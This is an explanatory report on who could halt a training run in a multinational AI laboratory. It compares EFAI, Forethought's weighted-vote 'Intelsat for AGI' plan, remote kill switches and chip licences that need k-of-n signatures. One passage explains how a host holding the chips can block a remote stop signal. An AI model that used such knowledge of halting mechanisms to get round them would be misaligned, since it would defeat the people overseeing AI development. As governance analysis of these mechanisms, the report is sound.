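# Who can halt a training run in a multinational AI laboratory

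## What it means to halt a training run, and who in a joint lab could order it

A multinational AI laboratory is a research organisation that several states own and fund together to build frontier AI models, which are among the most capable anyone can make at the time. No such laboratory is operating yet. Seven European governments launched the closest thing to one in December 2026, and scholars and think tanks have drawn up plans for larger ones. Any such laboratory needs a rule for who may stop the training or release of a model when someone believes it has become dangerous. That power could belong to an engineer on the night shift, a vote of governments, or somebody in between. The most important considerations are how fast the holder can act and how well the rule resists misuse by a member that invokes safety to hold back its rivals.

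### How a run proceeds

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input, such as a question or a page of computer code, into an output. A training run is the computation that sets those numbers. It takes weeks or months and uses thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which have to work in step.

In pre-training, the first stage, the software feeds the model enormous amounts of text, code and images, makes it predict the next piece, measures the error, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. It repeats this many thousands of times, sometimes more than a million. Developers don't write particular abilities into the model at this stage. Abilities emerge as the error falls, and developers discover them by testing, so a hazard can turn up halfway through a run that looked harmless when it was planned.

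Post-training then turns the raw predictor into a usable assistant or agent. The model trains on examples of good answers, then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts. This stage used to be a small part of the cost of training and is now a large part. Much of a model's skill at working alone through long tasks comes from post-training, so a laboratory that checked its model only at the end of pre-training would miss much of that skill.

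Internal use usually follows, before the public hears about the model. Staff use it to write the laboratory's own code, run experiments and help build its successor. This is already deployment, and an agent with access to the laboratory's systems can do damage even if it never gets outside them. To release the model to outside users, the laboratory can either keep the parameters on its own servers and let people send requests to the model, or publish the parameters for anyone to download.

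A run can nearly always stop and start again, because the training software regularly saves its state to disk. The saved state holds the parameters, the running averages that the training method uses to decide the next adjustment, and the position reached in the data. Engineers can load it onto the same cluster, or a similar one, and continue, and they routinely do so for reasons unrelated to safety. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that training its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or nearly eight times a day. Most of the interruptions were hardware faults, and the cluster was still productive more than 90 per cent of the time. In engineering terms, an orderly safety pause is the same kind of interruption, only longer. A sudden stop, such as a power cut, also loses any work done since the last saved state.

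A pause leaves chips idle and delays the run. *Frontier AI initiative*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train at the frontier. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a 100-day run. Each day then costs $10 million, and a two-week halt costs $140 million. The true loss would probably be smaller, because salaries and earlier experiments take up part of such a budget, idle chips use less electricity, and the laboratory can give them other work.

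Lost time is harder to recover. CFG estimates that the cost of developing a frontier model grows by a factor of 3.5 each year, or about 11 per cent a month. If that pace holds, a laboratory that halts for a month will have to spend about a tenth more to reach the frontier.

### Four different acts

Halting a training run can mean refusing to start it, pausing it, ending it, or withdrawing the finished model from use. A rule that treats all four alike will be too strict for some and too loose for others.

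Refusing to start a run is the cheapest option, at least if the decision comes before the laboratory has reserved the chips, and the people who refused can change their minds the next day. They also have the least information, because the model does not exist yet and they can judge only from the training plan and the behaviour of smaller or older models. A hold point, which is a stage the work may not pass until a named body approves, suits this moment well.

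A pause is easy to reverse at first, but after some months the chips have gone to other projects, the engineers who knew the run's quirks have moved on, and newer methods may make it cheaper to start over than to resume. A long enough pause therefore ends the run without anyone deciding to end it, so it matters who has to vote for an extension. Pausing also doesn't remove the danger posed by the partly trained model. If the model can already help someone build a weapon, a thief who copies its saved state gets that ability whether or not the cluster is running.

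Whether ending a run is final depends on what happens to the saved states. If the laboratory keeps them, it has in effect paused the run with no date for resuming. Deleting them loses everything the laboratory spent on the run, along with the evidence researchers would need to find out whether the alarm was justified. It seems sensible to ask for wider agreement before a deletion than before a pause, and to guard the saved states closely in the meantime.

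Withdrawing a model already in use depends on how the laboratory released it. If the parameters sit on its own servers, staff can cut off access within minutes and restore it just as quickly, though a hospital or ministry that relies on the model will suffer in the meantime. If the laboratory has published the parameters, it cannot withdraw the model, because nobody can recall the copies. A joint laboratory may also have given its member states copies for national use, a situation ordinary companies seldom face. Withdrawing the model would then require every government to delete its copy and convince the others that it had done so.

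Publishing a model is therefore the only step in its lifecycle that no later halt can undo, and a strict hold point at that step imposes the smallest burden relative to what it protects.

### Who could hold the power

Plans for joint laboratories differ a good deal, but most include the same few bodies. The member states vote in a council, either with one vote each or with votes weighted by investment. A director heads the staff and runs the laboratory day to day. Some plans add a safety board, a group of experts inside the laboratory with its own say over risky steps. The host state has police and courts where the laboratory or its data centres stand, and can reach the machines whatever the charter provides.

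Staff are the first to see trouble. The engineers who watch a run can already stop it for a technical fault without asking anyone, and a rule could let them do the same when a test result alarms them. They know the model best and can act within minutes. But their careers depend on the director, so the right would have little effect in practice without firm protection for a junior employee who stops a run worth millions a day.

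A safety board is slower because its members need a briefing before they can judge, but it can draw on people whose pay and promotion do not depend on the model being released. Its independence depends on who appoints its members, who can dismiss them, and whether they see test results directly or through the director's office.

The director can act as fast as the staff and has the authority to keep a halt in place. But the director also answers to the council for progress. If the council hired the director to build a frontier model and asks at every meeting why it is late, the director has a steady incentive to put off investigating a worrying result.

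A council vote carries the most legitimacy, because the states that pay for a halt also decide on it. It is also the slowest option, because delegates need instructions from their capitals, ministries have to consult their own experts, and a weekend can pass before anyone reads the file. If votes are weighted, two or three large investors may decide the result.

The last possibility is that any one member state may stop the work alone. This allows a quick halt, provided the state has heard of the danger. A government that trusts neither the director nor its partners may refuse to join on any other terms. But this power also gives every member leverage over the others, and some will want to use it for purposes other than safety.

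These powers can be combined, and some of the most important choices concern what happens when nobody decides. A run in progress continues by default, so a council that cannot agree to halt it lets it go on. At a hold point, the same deadlock stops the work. The voting threshold alone therefore shows little about who has more control. A unanimity rule lets any member block the work if it applies to passing a hold point, but lets any member block a halt if it applies to calling one. The right to order a restart matters as much. An engineer's power to halt a run for twelve hours, after which the director may resume it, differs greatly from a power to halt it until the council votes.

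### Halts that are false, missed or strategic

A false halt stops a run when there was no real danger, for example because a test misfired or an expert misread a result, and the laboratory loses days of work. A missed halt is a failure to stop a run when the danger was real. Every rule about who can halt a run trades one error against the other. The more people who can stop a run alone, the fewer dangers will be missed and the more false halts there will be.

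A false halt is easier to notice than a missed one. It shows up in the accounts at once, whereas a missed halt may come to light only later, through an accident, or never, if the laboratory is lucky. Even a halt that prevents a disaster can look like a false one to an impatient council, because no disaster occurred.

A strategic halt is one called on safety grounds to slow or pressure a rival. It is defined by its motive, so the danger may also be real. A government may be honestly worried about a test result and also pleased that the delay helps its own industry. The usual remedy, a penalty for bad faith, is therefore hard to apply. The other members would have to prove what the government was thinking, and a government that has prepared its case will have an expert willing to sign the warning. Members can also oppose a halt out of self-interest, since those that expect to profit from the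 model have a strong reason to argue that the warning is exaggerated.

### Why rivalry among the owners makes it harder

When people in a company disagree about halting a training run, the chief executive or the board can settle it. Sovereign states have no higher authority over them unless they create one by treaty. A member state that loses a vote on a halt can withhold its next contribution, recall its staff or leave, and the other members know this when they vote.

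Judging whether a model is dangerous also requires knowing what it can do and how its developers got it to do that, which members would rather not tell one another. CFG warns that a European frontier laboratory would be a lucrative target for espionage and theft, and wants adequate security around its sensitive research. That is good advice, but each restriction on access leaves someone with less evidence when a danger is reported. A delegate who may not see the test results has to choose between trusting the director and trusting a rival's expert.

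The same halt also harms some members more than others. A state with no AI industry of its own depends on the joint model and bears the full effect of a delay. A state with a strong national developer may lose little, and could even gain if that firm uses the time to catch up. France, for example, is home to Mistral, which trains its own models. Nobody has suggested that France would abuse a halt to help Mistral, but the rule also has to hold under future governments.

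Rivalry with outsiders pushes the other way, because members that all fear falling behind American or Chinese laboratories may agree too easily that a warning can wait. CFG argues that a public-private non-profit would escape some of the commercial and geopolitical pressure to "release or perish" that it sees at the leading companies. Such a laboratory may well escape the commercial pressure. But CFG also urges Europe to act at once, before the cost of entry becomes prohibitive, and the staff of a laboratory founded to catch up will feel that urgency when they decide whether to halt a run.

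### The European Future AI Initiative

European plans for a joint laboratory have mostly borrowed the name of CERN, the particle-physics organisation near Geneva that European states run together. The most detailed plan, *Building CERN for AI* by the think tank CFG, estimated the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years. It proposed making the laboratory a Joint Undertaking, a body that the EU sets up under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union to carry out research with partners. It also proposed tiers of membership so that more countries could join later without gaining access to sensitive technology. Tiers would limit how many governments can interfere in a decision to halt, but an outer member might have to live with the consequences of a model whose test results it is not allowed to read.

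Governments went on to build something much smaller. According to *Frontier AI Initiative* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI policy database, the European Commission introduced a scheme of that name within its Apply AI Strategy. CFG described France, Germany and the Commission as its sponsors and expected it to launch in the first quarter of 2026, but that date slipped. On 6 February, Bertuzzi (2026) reported for the news service MLex, in *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*, that funding, location and leadership were still undecided.

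On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, together with the Commission, launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris. It looks like the same project under a new name, since the sponsors overlap and it is also a non-profit laboratory with public and private money. The Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) sets out the terms. The first phase is to provide more than €1 billion. Private founding partners, among them the German group Schwarz Digits and the American chip maker AMD, have committed €800 million over five years. The participating countries also plan to give the laboratory 100 million GPU hours a year on public computers for five years. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, the laboratory is expected to start operating in the second quarter of 2027.

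The computing time comes to about 274,000 GPU hours a day, or roughly 11,400 chips running day and night. If an hour costs €2, an assumed price that varies with the chip, leaving them all idle for a day would waste about €550,000, roughly a twentieth of the daily cost of the billion-dollar run above. Meta reported that its largest Llama 3 model took about 31 million GPU hours to train, so a year's allowance would cover about three runs of that 2024 size on comparable chips. By this measure EFAI will start well behind the leading companies, and its first halts are unlikely to involve the world's most dangerous model.

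EFAI's research programme could still raise the question early. Bertuzzi listed the likely priorities as reinforcement learning, agentic AI (systems that carry out long tasks on their own), AI for the physical world, and models that simulate their surroundings. Agents are a risk in internal use, before any release. The Élysée also describes the laboratory as open, with work based on open science and leading to new companies. If EFAI publishes model parameters, it will lose the power to withdraw those models. If a model moves to a start-up, its new owners may not be bound by the laboratory's halt rule.

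The published terms cover money, computing time and legal form, but they don't settle who may stop a training run. The only governing body publicly named so far is an advisory committee. Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026) lists Piotr Sankowski, head of Poland's IDEAS research institute, as a member. An advisory committee can warn of a problem, but it would need additional authority to halt a run.

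The legal form offers better clues. EFAI is to become a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC). The Commission has promised to fast-track the consortium, but it does not yet exist. The 2022 EU decision that created EDICs requires an assembly of members with full decision-making powers and a director who acts as the executive. Private entities may join if the statutes allow it, but the member states must together keep the majority of the votes, however much the private members pay. The Commission attends the assembly without a vote but can veto decisions on activities financed by centrally managed EU programmes. EFAI will therefore have the equivalent of a joint laboratory's council and director from its first day. It will have a safety board, or a protected right for staff to halt a run, only if the founders include one in the statutes.

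They will also have to choose how the assembly votes. CFG firmly advises the laboratory to move away from consensus, citing the trouble that earlier European ventures had with it. Its argument about delivering research quickly is fair. If majority voting also applied to halts, no single state could block a run or a halt. A small member with a well-founded worry would then need to find allies quickly.

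The statutes may not fully determine who can halt a run, because the GPU hours will come from public computers that the participating countries own or share. A government that withdrew its machines mid-run would halt whatever was running on them, without holding a vote or having to give a reason.

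## Halting by weighted vote: the "Intelsat for AGI" proposal

EFAI's founders have not yet decided how their assembly will vote. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes voting rules for a much larger joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. The philosopher William MacAskill wrote the proposal at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very capable AI. He models the project on Intelsat, the organisation through which the US and its allies built the first global network of communications satellites in the 1960s. Most decisions, including most about a halt, would go to a weighted vote in which one country has the majority.

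### Members and shares

Nine states would found the project. The US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand belong to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership and already have arrangements for sharing secrets. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany qualify because the world's chip makers depend on them. Taiwan manufactures most of the most advanced chips but is not a founder, because Forethought hopes leaving it out will make China more willing to join. Other states and large companies could buy in later.

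Countries would vote according to their share of the equity. The US would hold 52 per cent and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to all states "in good standing", chiefly those that agree not to train frontier models themselves, with half divided equally and half by population. The project would sell the remaining 23 per cent in stages to pay for successive training runs. Companies and individuals could buy shares and collect profits, but only countries would vote. The council, which the proposal calls a board of governors, would seat every country with more than 1 per cent of the investment.

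A simple majority would settle most questions. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. Forethought counts three things as major: the goals that developers give the AI, the release of model parameters, and decisions on deployment. A plain-English draft treaty in an appendix has a longer list, which adds items such as choosing the company to do the development work, excluding a would-be member and enforcing the project's agreements. But the draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes for these decisions, without the agreement of six founders.

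This looks like an oversight, but it would change who can stop a release. If six founders have to agree, any four can block a deployment, and four of the smaller ones might hold only 7.5 per cent of the votes. Under the draft treaty, opponents would need more than a third of all votes, so the eight smaller founders could block a deployment only if they also won over more than half of the other shareholders' votes.

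### What the rules mean for a halt

Neither list of major decisions includes pausing or ending a training run, so a simple majority would decide. The US would always have one, because the other members could cast at most 48 per cent of the vote. It could order a pause, refuse one that every other member wanted, or lift one soon after it began. The lists are open-ended, so a member might argue that a pause belongs on them, but the council would probably settle this by simple majority too. The same applies to ending a run and deleting its saved states, where the case for requiring wider agreement is stronger.

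Deployment differs because the US would normally need partners' votes to release a model, so a deadlock would keep the model inside the laboratory. It is less clear who could withdraw a model already in use. The main text of the proposal lists "deployment decisions" as major, which seems to include withdrawal. If it does, withdrawing a dangerous model would take two-thirds of the votes, and the US alone could block it. The draft treaty lists only "when to deploy a model", which would leave withdrawal to a simple majority, so the US could decide it alone.

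Forethought also doesn't specify whether deployment includes internal use. If internal use doesn't count, the US alone could let an unreleased model help build its successor. MacAskill particularly wants the option to slow down at that stage, when AI is speeding up its own development.

How strong the US position is depends on who votes, and the proposal leaves this partly open. States in good standing receive their 10 per cent without investing, and the draft treaty lists influence over decisions only among the benefits of membership, so they probably don't vote. Shares that companies own carry no votes, and neither do shares that nobody has bought yet. If all these drop out of the count, the US has a larger portion of the votes than of the equity:

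| Who votes | Total votes | US portion | Extra votes the US needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nine founders only | 67 | 77.6% | none |
| Founders and states in good standing | 77 | 67.5% | none |
| Founders and states that have bought the whole 23% | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| All of these | 100 | 52% | 14.7 |

Before the project has sold any shares, the draft treaty's rule would let the US take major decisions even if every other founder objected. Under the six-founder rule, the US would still need the support of five other founders.

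The members could also read "two-thirds" as two-thirds of all the equity, voting or not. The US would then need 14.7 more percentage points. If only founders voted, those points would have to come from partners who hold 15 in total, so a founder with half a per cent could block any deployment. Under all of these readings, the US keeps its majority over ordinary decisions, including pauses.

The proposal removes much of the motive for a strategic halt, because members would stop training frontier models for AI research outside the project. But the draft treaty lets a member carry out a run of more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, roughly the scale of a frontier model, if the project approves it and checks that the model will not gain the ability to automate much AI research. Approving such a run is not listed as a major decision, so as the text stands, the US could halt the joint run while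 approving one by an American company.

The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the work. The engineers running the machines would be a contractor's employees, and an order to halt would come from their employer's client. Choosing the contractor takes two-thirds of the votes, so replacing one that was slow to obey could be difficult.

The other member governments have one check on training that does not require a vote. They can decline to buy shares, since share sales pay for successive runs. This might delay a run that has not started, but it would not affect one already under way.

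### Agreeing on the conditions in advance

One clause of the draft treaty could weaken American control over pauses. It commits the project to a responsible scaling policy, which members would adopt by a supermajority of the votes. Several AI companies already have such policies. These policies list dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and the safeguards a developer must have in place before it continues with a model that has those abilities.

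Suppose the joint laboratory's policy required staff to test the model after each tenth of a run and, if it could carry out a week of AI research unaided, to pause until the laboratory's security reached a stated level. The pause would begin as soon as the result came in, without a delegate having to propose it. The members would have agreed to this rule months earlier, before anyone knew whose interests it would hurt. The US could lift the pause only by meeting the security condition or getting the policy changed.

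Much would depend on who decides whether a condition has been met. If the council decided by simple majority, the US could rule every time that the model had fallen just short. The draft treaty offers a better precedent, since an expert committee would decide, if necessary, when the project has reached AGI. A similar committee could rule on test results.

The members would also have to close two gaps in the text. The draft requires a supermajority to adopt the policy but sets no threshold for suspending or amending it. It also makes enforcement of the project's agreements a major decision. If that includes enforcing the scaling policy against the laboratory, a pause required by the policy might still need two-thirds of the votes, and the US could block it.

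The project should have a scaling policy before its first large run, but it may not have sold any shares by then. If only the founders voted, the US would have 77.6 per cent of the vote and could adopt any policy it wanted, which could defeat the safeguard. The other founders would do better to negotiate the policy along with the treaty, while the US still needs their signatures. Even a good policy can't list dangers that nobody has thought of, so the members would still need a way to halt a run on judgement alone.

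### How Intelsat voted

Intelsat began with a similar imbalance. In the early 1960s the US could build and launch communications satellites and its allies could not. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the US government wanted a quick success after the Soviet Union's firsts in space, and also wanted to prevent a private monopoly by the telephone company AT&T, which would have served mainly rich countries. In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company with a mandate to set up a global system with other nations.

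In a position paper of February 1964, which appears in the State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, the US made getting a system into operation as soon as possible its top objective and predicted that the Europeans would mainly want assurance that it would not monopolise the system indefinitely. In August 1964 the two sides, with Canada, Japan and Australia, agreed on interim arrangements that favoured the US, in return for a commitment by everyone to negotiate permanent ones later.

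Under the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966), each member had as many votes as its quota, the percentage of the costs it paid. The negotiators based quotas on estimates of international telephone traffic. The US had 61 per cent, the UK 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each. Forethought gives the American figure as 60.1, but the quotas in the treaty's annex add up to 100 only if it is 61.

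A committee ran Intelsat and was supposed to seek unanimity. If members couldn't agree, a majority of the votes cast could decide ordinary matters, and the US held a majority by itself. But the US still needed other members present, because a quorum required members with at least 8.5 votes besides the largest member's. The draft treaty for AGI contains no such requirement.

Fourteen kinds of decision needed more votes, including those on budgets, large contracts, launches and the type of satellite. Members in favour had to hold at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member, the US, which meant 73.5 out of 100. The other members together had only 39 votes, so none of these decisions could pass without American consent. The US also needed European support, because Canada, Australia and Japan held 3.75, 2.75 and 2.0 votes, or 8.5 together, and at least four more had to come from European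 members.

If the committee had not settled certain matters within 60 days of a proposal, the margin fell from 12.5 to 8.5, exactly the combined vote of Canada, Australia and Japan. A united Europe could therefore delay a contract for two months, after which the US could go ahead if all three supported it. If even one of them sided with the Europeans, the contract stayed blocked.

The negotiators applied this falling threshold only to the type of satellite, budgets, contracts and launches, and only where these served the goals of a first satellite in 1965 and basic global coverage in 1967. The threshold stayed at 12.5 for charges, ground station standards and new members' financial terms, however long a dispute lasted. A delay on those matters would have been inconvenient but would not have prevented launches.

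Forethought reports that the committee took most decisions unanimously. This may not mean that members agreed, because those who expect to lose a vote often give way before it happens. Abbott Washburn, a US negotiator, recalled early Intelsat in an interview for COMSAT History as "very much a creature of the United States". A cap on newcomers' quotas kept the American share just above 50 per cent however many states joined.

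The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 per cent and ended COMSAT's role as manager after a transition that lasted until 1979. MacAskill's draft treaty copies Intelsat's promise of permanent arrangements, which would be due five years after the project develops AGI or in 2045, whichever is sooner. That schedule suits satellites better than AI. An ally that waited nine years for a fair vote in Intelsat lost influence and perhaps some contracts, but in an AI laboratory the training runs that most need halting might take place before the renegotiation begins.

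### A falling threshold for restarting a run

The AGI proposal has no equivalent of Intelsat's 60-day rule. It would be useful in a dispute over when a paused run may resume.

Adding pauses to the list of major decisions would backfire, although it would be the simplest amendment. A pause would then need two-thirds of the votes, the US could still block it, and smaller members could now block a pause that the US wanted. It would be better to keep pausing easy and make the restart a major decision, so that a deadlock leaves the run stopped. However, a minority could then keep it stopped permanently, out of fear or to gain leverage over something else. Lowering the threshold for a restart over time would limit that power but not remove it.

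If only the nine founders voted, the eight smaller ones split their 15 votes equally, and Intelsat's margins applied, the US would at first need 12.5 votes from the others to restart a paused run, which means seven of its eight partners. Any two partners could therefore keep the run stopped. After 60 days the US would need only 8.5 votes, or five partners, so it would take four to prolong the pause. A single partner with a grudge could not hold up the work, but half the partners could if they believed a warning, until they were satisfied. These figures assume that somebody has already paused the run. Under the proposal as written, only the US could do that by vote.

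The rule assumes that support for a halt will grow with the evidence if the warning is genuine and shrink if it is a pretext. That seems reasonable when all members can examine the test results. When they can't, the delay helps whoever wants to restart, and a laboratory under pressure might withhold unfavorable results until day 61. The countdown should therefore start only once every voting member has the evidence. The threshold for restarting should never fall to a simple majority, because the US could then restart any run by waiting.

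Sixty days, a short time in a satellite programme, is a long time in a training run. At $10 million a day, a pause that long would leave $600 million of computing idle, and at the pace CFG estimates, the cost of reaching the frontier would rise by about 23 per cent in the meantime. Two weeks might be more realistic, although some safety tests take longer.

The margins would need recalculating too, because Intelsat's negotiators fitted theirs to a particular set of members. In a fully subscribed AGI project, the other shareholders would have 48 votes between them. Opponents would need more than 35.5 of those votes to keep a run stopped at first, and more than 39.5 after the deadline. Few coalitions of governments would be that large. Each sale of shares would weaken the small members' power to keep a run stopped unless the treaty adjusted the margins automatically.

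### Objections, and MacAskill's doubts

Forethought acknowledges that an international project would be more bureaucratic than a purely American one. It might fall behind competitors, or manage the work so badly that people lost control of the AI. More governments with access would also make secrets harder to keep. In response, Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes giving the allies real influence over a small number of decisions and letting the US run the project day to day.

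If Washington were worried about a training run, it could order a pause within hours, whereas a two-thirds vote could take weeks, and the proposal sets no deadline for voting. This power does not help the allies when they are worried and Washington wants to continue.

MacAskill defends the 52 per cent share as necessary to secure American participation. The US leads in AI, and the likeliest alternative is a project that it dominates through its companies or its government. This is a strong argument for accepting an American majority, and the allies would gain a say over deployment that they otherwise lack. But the voting rules would give them no more power over pauses than they would have outside the project. Their protection would have to come from parts of the plan that need no council vote, such as the kill switches and the division of the model's parameters among the founders.

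Another argument for the proposal is that it would make halting easier. The project would pay for runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, and so get far enough ahead to slow down at dangerous moments. Forethought thinks being able to pause for even a few months could be very valuable, and MacAskill would accept AGI arriving sooner in exchange for better control over stopping and starting. But larger runs also bring dangerous abilities sooner, and a lead improves safety only if the country that holds it is willing to use it to pause, a choice the voting rules leave to the US.

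Outsiders could also erode the lead. According to a telegram in the State Department collection, Soviet officials in Geneva objected in June 1964 to American majority control of the satellite system, and the Americans replied that the country that pioneered the technology would inevitably have the main influence at first. The Soviet Union stayed out and launched a rival network in 1971, which remained small. An AI project could not count on its rivals being so far behind. A large country that stayed outside would keep training while the members argued about a restart, and each week of argument would make it harder to persuade them to be cautious.

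In notes to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the proposal, MacAskill concedes that the plan underrepresents most of the world's population and that the US might not accept the kill switches. He has also grown more hesitant about whether such a project is desirable at all. He now thinks it more likely that AI's improvement of its own software will have a relatively small effect, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to solve the problem of making AI do what people intend. He expects many of the proposal's specifics to be wrong and does not plan to take the research further, so leaving out pauses may not have been a considered choice.

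The proposal does not cover restarts, and the allies would have the best chance of winning a say over them before they signed. Forethought points out that the US depends on other countries for chips, chip-making machines and some of its researchers, and that they could threaten to withhold these or to build a rival project. Once the US had the machines and 52 per cent of the votes, the allies would have much less leverage.

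## Halting by a single state: kill switches, shared locks and a draft treaty's veto

Under the Intelsat-style voting rules, the eight founders other than the US cannot pause a training run that Washington wants to continue. Forethought's proposal partly compensates for this by putting kill switches in the project's data centres, accessible to the leaders of all nine founding countries. The data centres would be spread across those countries, with half of them in the US. The switches are meant to guard against an American defection, such as the US taking full control of the data centres once the project has created AGI.

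### A kill switch for every founder

The proposal doesn't explain how the switches would work, and the draft treaty in its appendix leaves them out. Presumably any one leader could shut down any data centre, since a switch that needed American consent would be useless against an American seizure. Each founding state would then have a veto over the work. A prime minister convinced by an engineer's warning could stop a run in minutes, without a council meeting.

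Cutting the power would be a crude way to stop a training run. If the data centre was also running an older model for hospitals and ministries, that model would stop too. The run's saved states would survive, so training could resume, but the proposal has no rule for who decides when to switch the machines back on. If the project's managers could restart at will, the halt might last an hour. If they needed the consent of the leader who had used the switch, one founder could stop the project for good.

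That second possibility gives every founder leverage. Few members would gain an advantage in the AI race by halting a run, but a founder could threaten to do so during a dispute over tariffs or troops. If the project's runs cost $3 billion to $10 billion over 100 days, each day of shutdown would waste $30 million to $100 million. Having nine separate switch-holders would also make false halts more likely.

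In a variant of the scheme, each founder would own its share of the chips and could destroy only those. This would make a halt expensive for the government that called it, which should discourage frivolous halts. It would also make governments slow to act on a real but uncertain warning, because destroyed chips cannot be recovered. A small founder could do little by itself. If ownership followed equity, the eight smaller founders would together own 15 per cent of the chips, an average of less than 2 per cent each. Destroying one founder's chips would interrupt the run, because the chips work in step, but engineers could load the last saved state onto the remaining machines and continue slightly more slowly. The eight could do far more damage if each owned the data centres on its own soil, which would add up to half of the total.

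MacAskill's doubt that the US would accept the kill switches is understandable, because Washington would be paying for 52 per cent of a project that any of eight other governments could shut down. The US might accept the ownership variant more readily because it would not affect American machines, but for the same reason it would protect the allies less.

Remote kill switches would also work well with a cooperative host state but badly against a hostile one, which is the situation they are meant for. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) points out that a chip's owner controls what information reaches it and can therefore block any signal telling it to stop. If the US had seized a data centre in Texas, American engineers could disconnect the cable that carried the order from Canberra or The Hague. The allies could still cut the power to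 the half of the machines on their own territory, but the American half would keep running.

### Chips that stop unless members sign

Petrie and colleagues conclude that the only reliable off-switch is a licence that expires. The chip needs a valid licence to operate, and anyone who wants to stop it can decline to renew. The host gains nothing by blocking messages, because the chip stops when no renewal arrives. This reverses the usual default, so the run stops unless enough members keep agreeing to it.

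Their report is the first of three that the British research agency ARIA commissioned on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. The design adds a small guarantee processor and a secure enclosure to an AI chip. The processor sits between the chip and the outside world, inspects what goes in and out, and can block the chip from working. The enclosure surrounds both, so that an owner who tries to get at the processor leaves visible damage or, in a stronger version, triggers a mechanism that ruins the chip.

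The technical volume, Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, sets out how such a processor can require approval from k of n parties, meaning any k members of a list of n. They describe it for updates to the chip's rules, and a licence to run can work the same way:

1. Each approving state makes a pair of linked numbers called keys. It keeps the private key secret, and the factory stores the public key in every guarantee processor.
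2. The states draft a licence, for example one that allows the chips to run until 30 June. Those that agree sign it with their private keys.
3. The processor computes a hash of the licence, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. It checks each signature against the hash and the stored public keys, ignores signers who are not on the list, and counts each state only once.
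4. When it has counted k valid signatures, it accepts the licence.
5. A clock inside the enclosure measures the time. If the licence expires before the processor has accepted a new one, the processor blocks the chip or restricts it to a short list of permitted uses.

With n states on the list and k signatures required, any n − k + 1 states can stop the chips by refusing to sign. If all nine founders must sign, one refusal is enough. If six must sign, it takes four refusals, and if any one signature will do, all nine have to refuse. The same hardware can therefore give every state a veto or none of them, depending on the k that the members choose.

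The length of the licence determines how quickly a refusal takes effect. Petrie and Aarne note that chips with three-month licences could keep running in breach of a new rule for three months. If alarms are equally likely on any day, the average wait would be about six and a half weeks, by which time many training runs would have finished. A daily licence would cut the wait to at most 24 hours. But if nine governments had to sign every day, a 100-day run would need 900 signatures, and a public holiday or a computer fault in one ministry could halt the work. Governments would probably automate the signing, and a state would then have to notice a danger and switch its signature off. Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering frequent licences through data diodes, links that carry data in only one direction, so that secrets can't leave by the same route.

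A licence can also limit computation instead of time. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a licence that allows a set amount of computation, which the chip tracks through measures such as clock cycles or energy use. A joint laboratory could issue a licence for each tenth of a training run. The chips would then enforce a hold point at the end of each tenth, and the members could look at test results before signing the next licence.

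Licences would still be too slow for an emergency, so the staff or the director would need a separate power to pause a run at once. The licence is more useful as a backstop, because the host state's partners could let it lapse if the host overruled the staff and restarted the machines.

### What a refusal to sign would stop

Expiry could do a lot of harm if chips stopped working entirely. Petrie and colleagues therefore suggest a baseline ruleset, a restricted mode that the chip falls back to when its licence expires. It might allow any computation on a cluster too small to be dangerous, and certain larger tasks that the authorities had approved in advance, such as answering users' requests with an existing model. A member that refused to sign would then stop the training of new models but, unlike one that cut the power, would let hospitals keep using the old one.

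The baseline would have to be right from the beginning. It is meant to protect users from the licensing states, so those states could not force anyone to replace it, and a loophole would stay open on every chip whose owner wanted to keep it. If the baseline allowed too little, a refusal to sign would threaten the economy. If it allowed too much, a laboratory might continue its research in fallback mode.

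*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the volume on treaties, describes a basic arrangement in which every approving state has to sign any change to the rules, but a smaller number, such as a majority, can extend how long the existing rules last. This power to extend is meant to prevent one state from holding the whole system hostage. It also means that one worried state can't halt anything, because it can't impose a new restriction without everyone's signature or let the old permission lapse if a majority renews it. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the most risk-tolerant state would set the limit for all of them.

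They also consider leaving out the extension and accepting that each state can stop everything. AI development would then continue only with the consent of all the major parties, which they think some people would find reasonable for a technology that could endanger everyone. The veto would also have a second use, since one of their options for keeping the balance of power is to let each bloc disable much of the others' AI computing. They don't expect the blocs to do this often, but the ability to do so is meant to give states that are falling behind enough leverage to make the leaders slow down or share their technology.

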